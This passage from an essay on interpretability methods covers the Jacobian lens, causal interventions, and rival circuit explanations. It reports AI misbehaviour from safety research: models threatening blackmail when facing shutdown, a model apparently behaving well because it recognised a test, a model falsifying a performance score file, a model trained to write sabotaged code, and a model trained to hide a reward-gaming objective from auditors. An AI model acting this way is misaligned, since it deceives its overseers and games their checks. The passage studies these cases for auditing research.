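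In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that a single token can express, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. Anthropic also reports that the patterns the lens detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The model may therefore have represented a concept even if the word for it is missing from the readout.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

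The same researchers examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a well-known safety test. The model plays an email assistant that discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this situation, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Someone observing its behaviour could conclude either that it would not blackmail anyone or that it had recognised the test.

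The readout contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The researchers then suppressed the patterns for these and related words and ran the test again. The emails were the same, but the model now threatened blackmail some of the time. Anthropic concludes that the model may have behaved well earlier partly because it recognised the test.

Suppressing a model's test-related patterns shows something its original answers could not. To learn this from behaviour, testers would have to write a more convincing scenario, which would change many features of the input at once. The intervention's result is also uncertain, because a large enough disturbance to a model's activations might make it behave worse for unrelated reasons. The natural control is to suppress equally strong patterns unrelated to tests.

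Readouts can also be ambiguous. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it the task of improving a system's performance score. The model edited the file containing the score, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false values. Anthropic treats this as a sign that the model knew what it was doing. That is plausible, but programmers also use "data manipulation" for honest work. In this case, the edit is better evidence of misconduct than the word.

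The words in a readout of a model's internal states are more informative when compared with a second model's readout. Anthropic's researchers trained one model to write subtly sabotaged code. When it answered ordinary coding requests, "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" appeared in the readout at the start of its response, even where the code looked unremarkable. An unmodified model's readout contained no similar words.

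### Searching for a hidden objective

In these examples the researchers knew, or could guess, what they were looking for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a harder test, an auditing game in which the investigators did not know what was wrong with the model. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues had trained it on invented documents about the biases of these systems, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and it had learned to exploit such biases. They had also trained it not to reveal this objective.

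Four teams investigated the model. Three received its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the model's answers, and did not discover it.

The result supports Casper and colleagues' case for giving auditors more than black-box access, but it does not show how much examining internal states helped. Only one team had black-box access, so its failure may be partly due to the people on it. More importantly, the other teams could search the training data, which contained the documents about the biases, and doing so does not require examining internal states. To separate the two advantages, researchers would need to give some teams the weights and others the training data, but no team both.

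When applied to a model trained to please biased reward models, the Jacobian lens brought up the words "reward" and "bias" without needing the training data. But the researchers who read those words already knew what the model had learned, and an auditor who did not might have overlooked them.

### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, the specific job it performs. An intervention that changes the output can establish that a component is relevant, but not what its role is. Suppose a referral program contains a cell that must hold "on" for any patient to receive a referral. Erasing the cell stops all referrals of smokers, even though the cell has nothing to do with smoking.

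The effect of an intervention also depends on how the rest of the system reacts. Temporarily silencing a certain area of a zebra finch's brain impairs the bird's song at once, but if researchers destroy the area permanently, the song recovers after a while. The temporary silencing apparently disturbs other circuits that can function without the area in the long run. In language models, when researchers remove a component that moves information between positions in the text, later components can partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

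A lack of effect can mislead here too, as it did when an observer edited one field at a time in the program that refers a patient if either field is yes. If a program keeps two copies of the smoker value, erasing one may change nothing. Similarly, when experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain in mice preparing to move, its pattern of activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the end of the delay before movement, which suggests that each side can restore the other.

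Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predict which later states will change, when and how, and which will stay the same. The swap from spider to ant meets this standard well because the proposed role predicted a specific new answer. The suppression of "fake" and "fictional" is less specific. The patterns may have led the model to behave well because it recognised a test, or because it treated the emails as a story in which blackmail seemed out of place.

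### Many explanations of one small network

Identifying the role of one state does not explain how a system reaches its answer. For that, researchers look for a circuit, a set of components whose connections together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that analysing features describes activations in isolation, while a circuit shows how they interact. (In the 1990s, some researchers instead described the states of certain networks as the states of a finite machine, much like Moore's.)

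Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such an explanation is unique. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to say yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes. This is the same rule as in the clinic where the program refers a patient if exactly one field is yes. There are several ways to compute it, including these:

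- Check whether at least one field is yes, check whether both are, and refer if the first check succeeds and the second fails.
- Check for "smoker but not local", check for "local but not smoker", and refer if either check succeeds.

The network was small enough to examine exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each gave every answer correctly when run without the rest of the network. Each circuit's activations were consistent with an average of about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started with two candidate methods and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each method's steps should. Both methods fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

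Two readings of what a neuron detects can fit all of its activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is the number of fields marked yes, so it is 0, 1 or 2. If we draw a line between 0 and 1, the neuron detects whether at least one field is yes, and if we draw it between 1 and 2, the neuron detects whether both are.

In this example, we could remove the disagreement by saying that the neuron counts. Some of the 45,543 explanations probably compete only because the experiment required every neuron to stand for a yes or a no. Many of the circuits may also overlap heavily. But this cannot account for everything, because both candidate methods passed some of the strictest tests researchers use, which intervene on the network's states.

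Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. More than one explanation remained even when they chose the simplest, and they doubt that we should dismiss an explanation just because it involves one more neuron than another. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four rules, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each.

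Language models are far larger than these networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but learning far more tasks should reduce it, and the experiment cannot show which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network for distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem is not confined to the smallest networks.

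Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's method stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, although the components that carried it out changed. Similarly, when researchers use automated tools to split activations into features, repeated runs may produce different features that occupy much the same part of the activation space. Researchers may therefore be able to agree on roughly what a model computes before they agree on which parts compute it.

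### How far the uncertainty shrinks

The tiny network makes the same decisions as Program A, but an observer who opened it would immediately see that it gives the postcode field a weight of about 1.1. Internal evidence still does not replace behavioural evidence, because researchers judge most claims about a mechanism by what the system does next.

She could then predict how the network will treat a form with a blank field. The network codes yes as +1 and no as −1. If a patient leaves the smoker field blank and the clinic codes it as 0, the smoker weight contributes nothing, and the network will refer the patient if the postcode field is yes. If she submits such a form and the prediction fails, she has misunderstood the network. If it succeeds, internal access has led her to a test she might never have thought of while looking only at complete forms.

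How much uncertainty remains depends on the claim. Internal access helps most with establishing whether a system registers a feature. Programs B and C were indistinguishable from outside, but the observer can tell them apart as soon as she finds the memory cell. In a language model, she can change one feature of the prompt and compare every activation. Almost every change to a prompt alters some activations, however, so finding a difference is of limited interest. She will usually want to know whether the model uses the difference, and for what.

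Behaviour alone can show that a system acts on a feature. Internal interventions also show how the feature has its effect, as in the spider example, and they can test an explanation without altering the text. Méloux and colleagues' results limit what these interventions can establish about the intermediate steps. In all their rival explanations, both fields affect the decision, so the clinic could rely on that without choosing between them. An engineer who wanted to alter an intermediate step would have to know which explanation was right, or at least which ones correctly predicted the effect of the change.

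Interpretation remains the hardest question to settle. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still dispute what the activity of the frog's prey-detecting cells represents, decades after its discovery. The weight of 1.1 in the tiny network raises the same problem. The observer can measure it exactly and predict its effect on every form. But the training data is better evidence of whether the postcode counts as a sign of smoking in the network, because the correct answers recorded who smoked, not who lived in the area.
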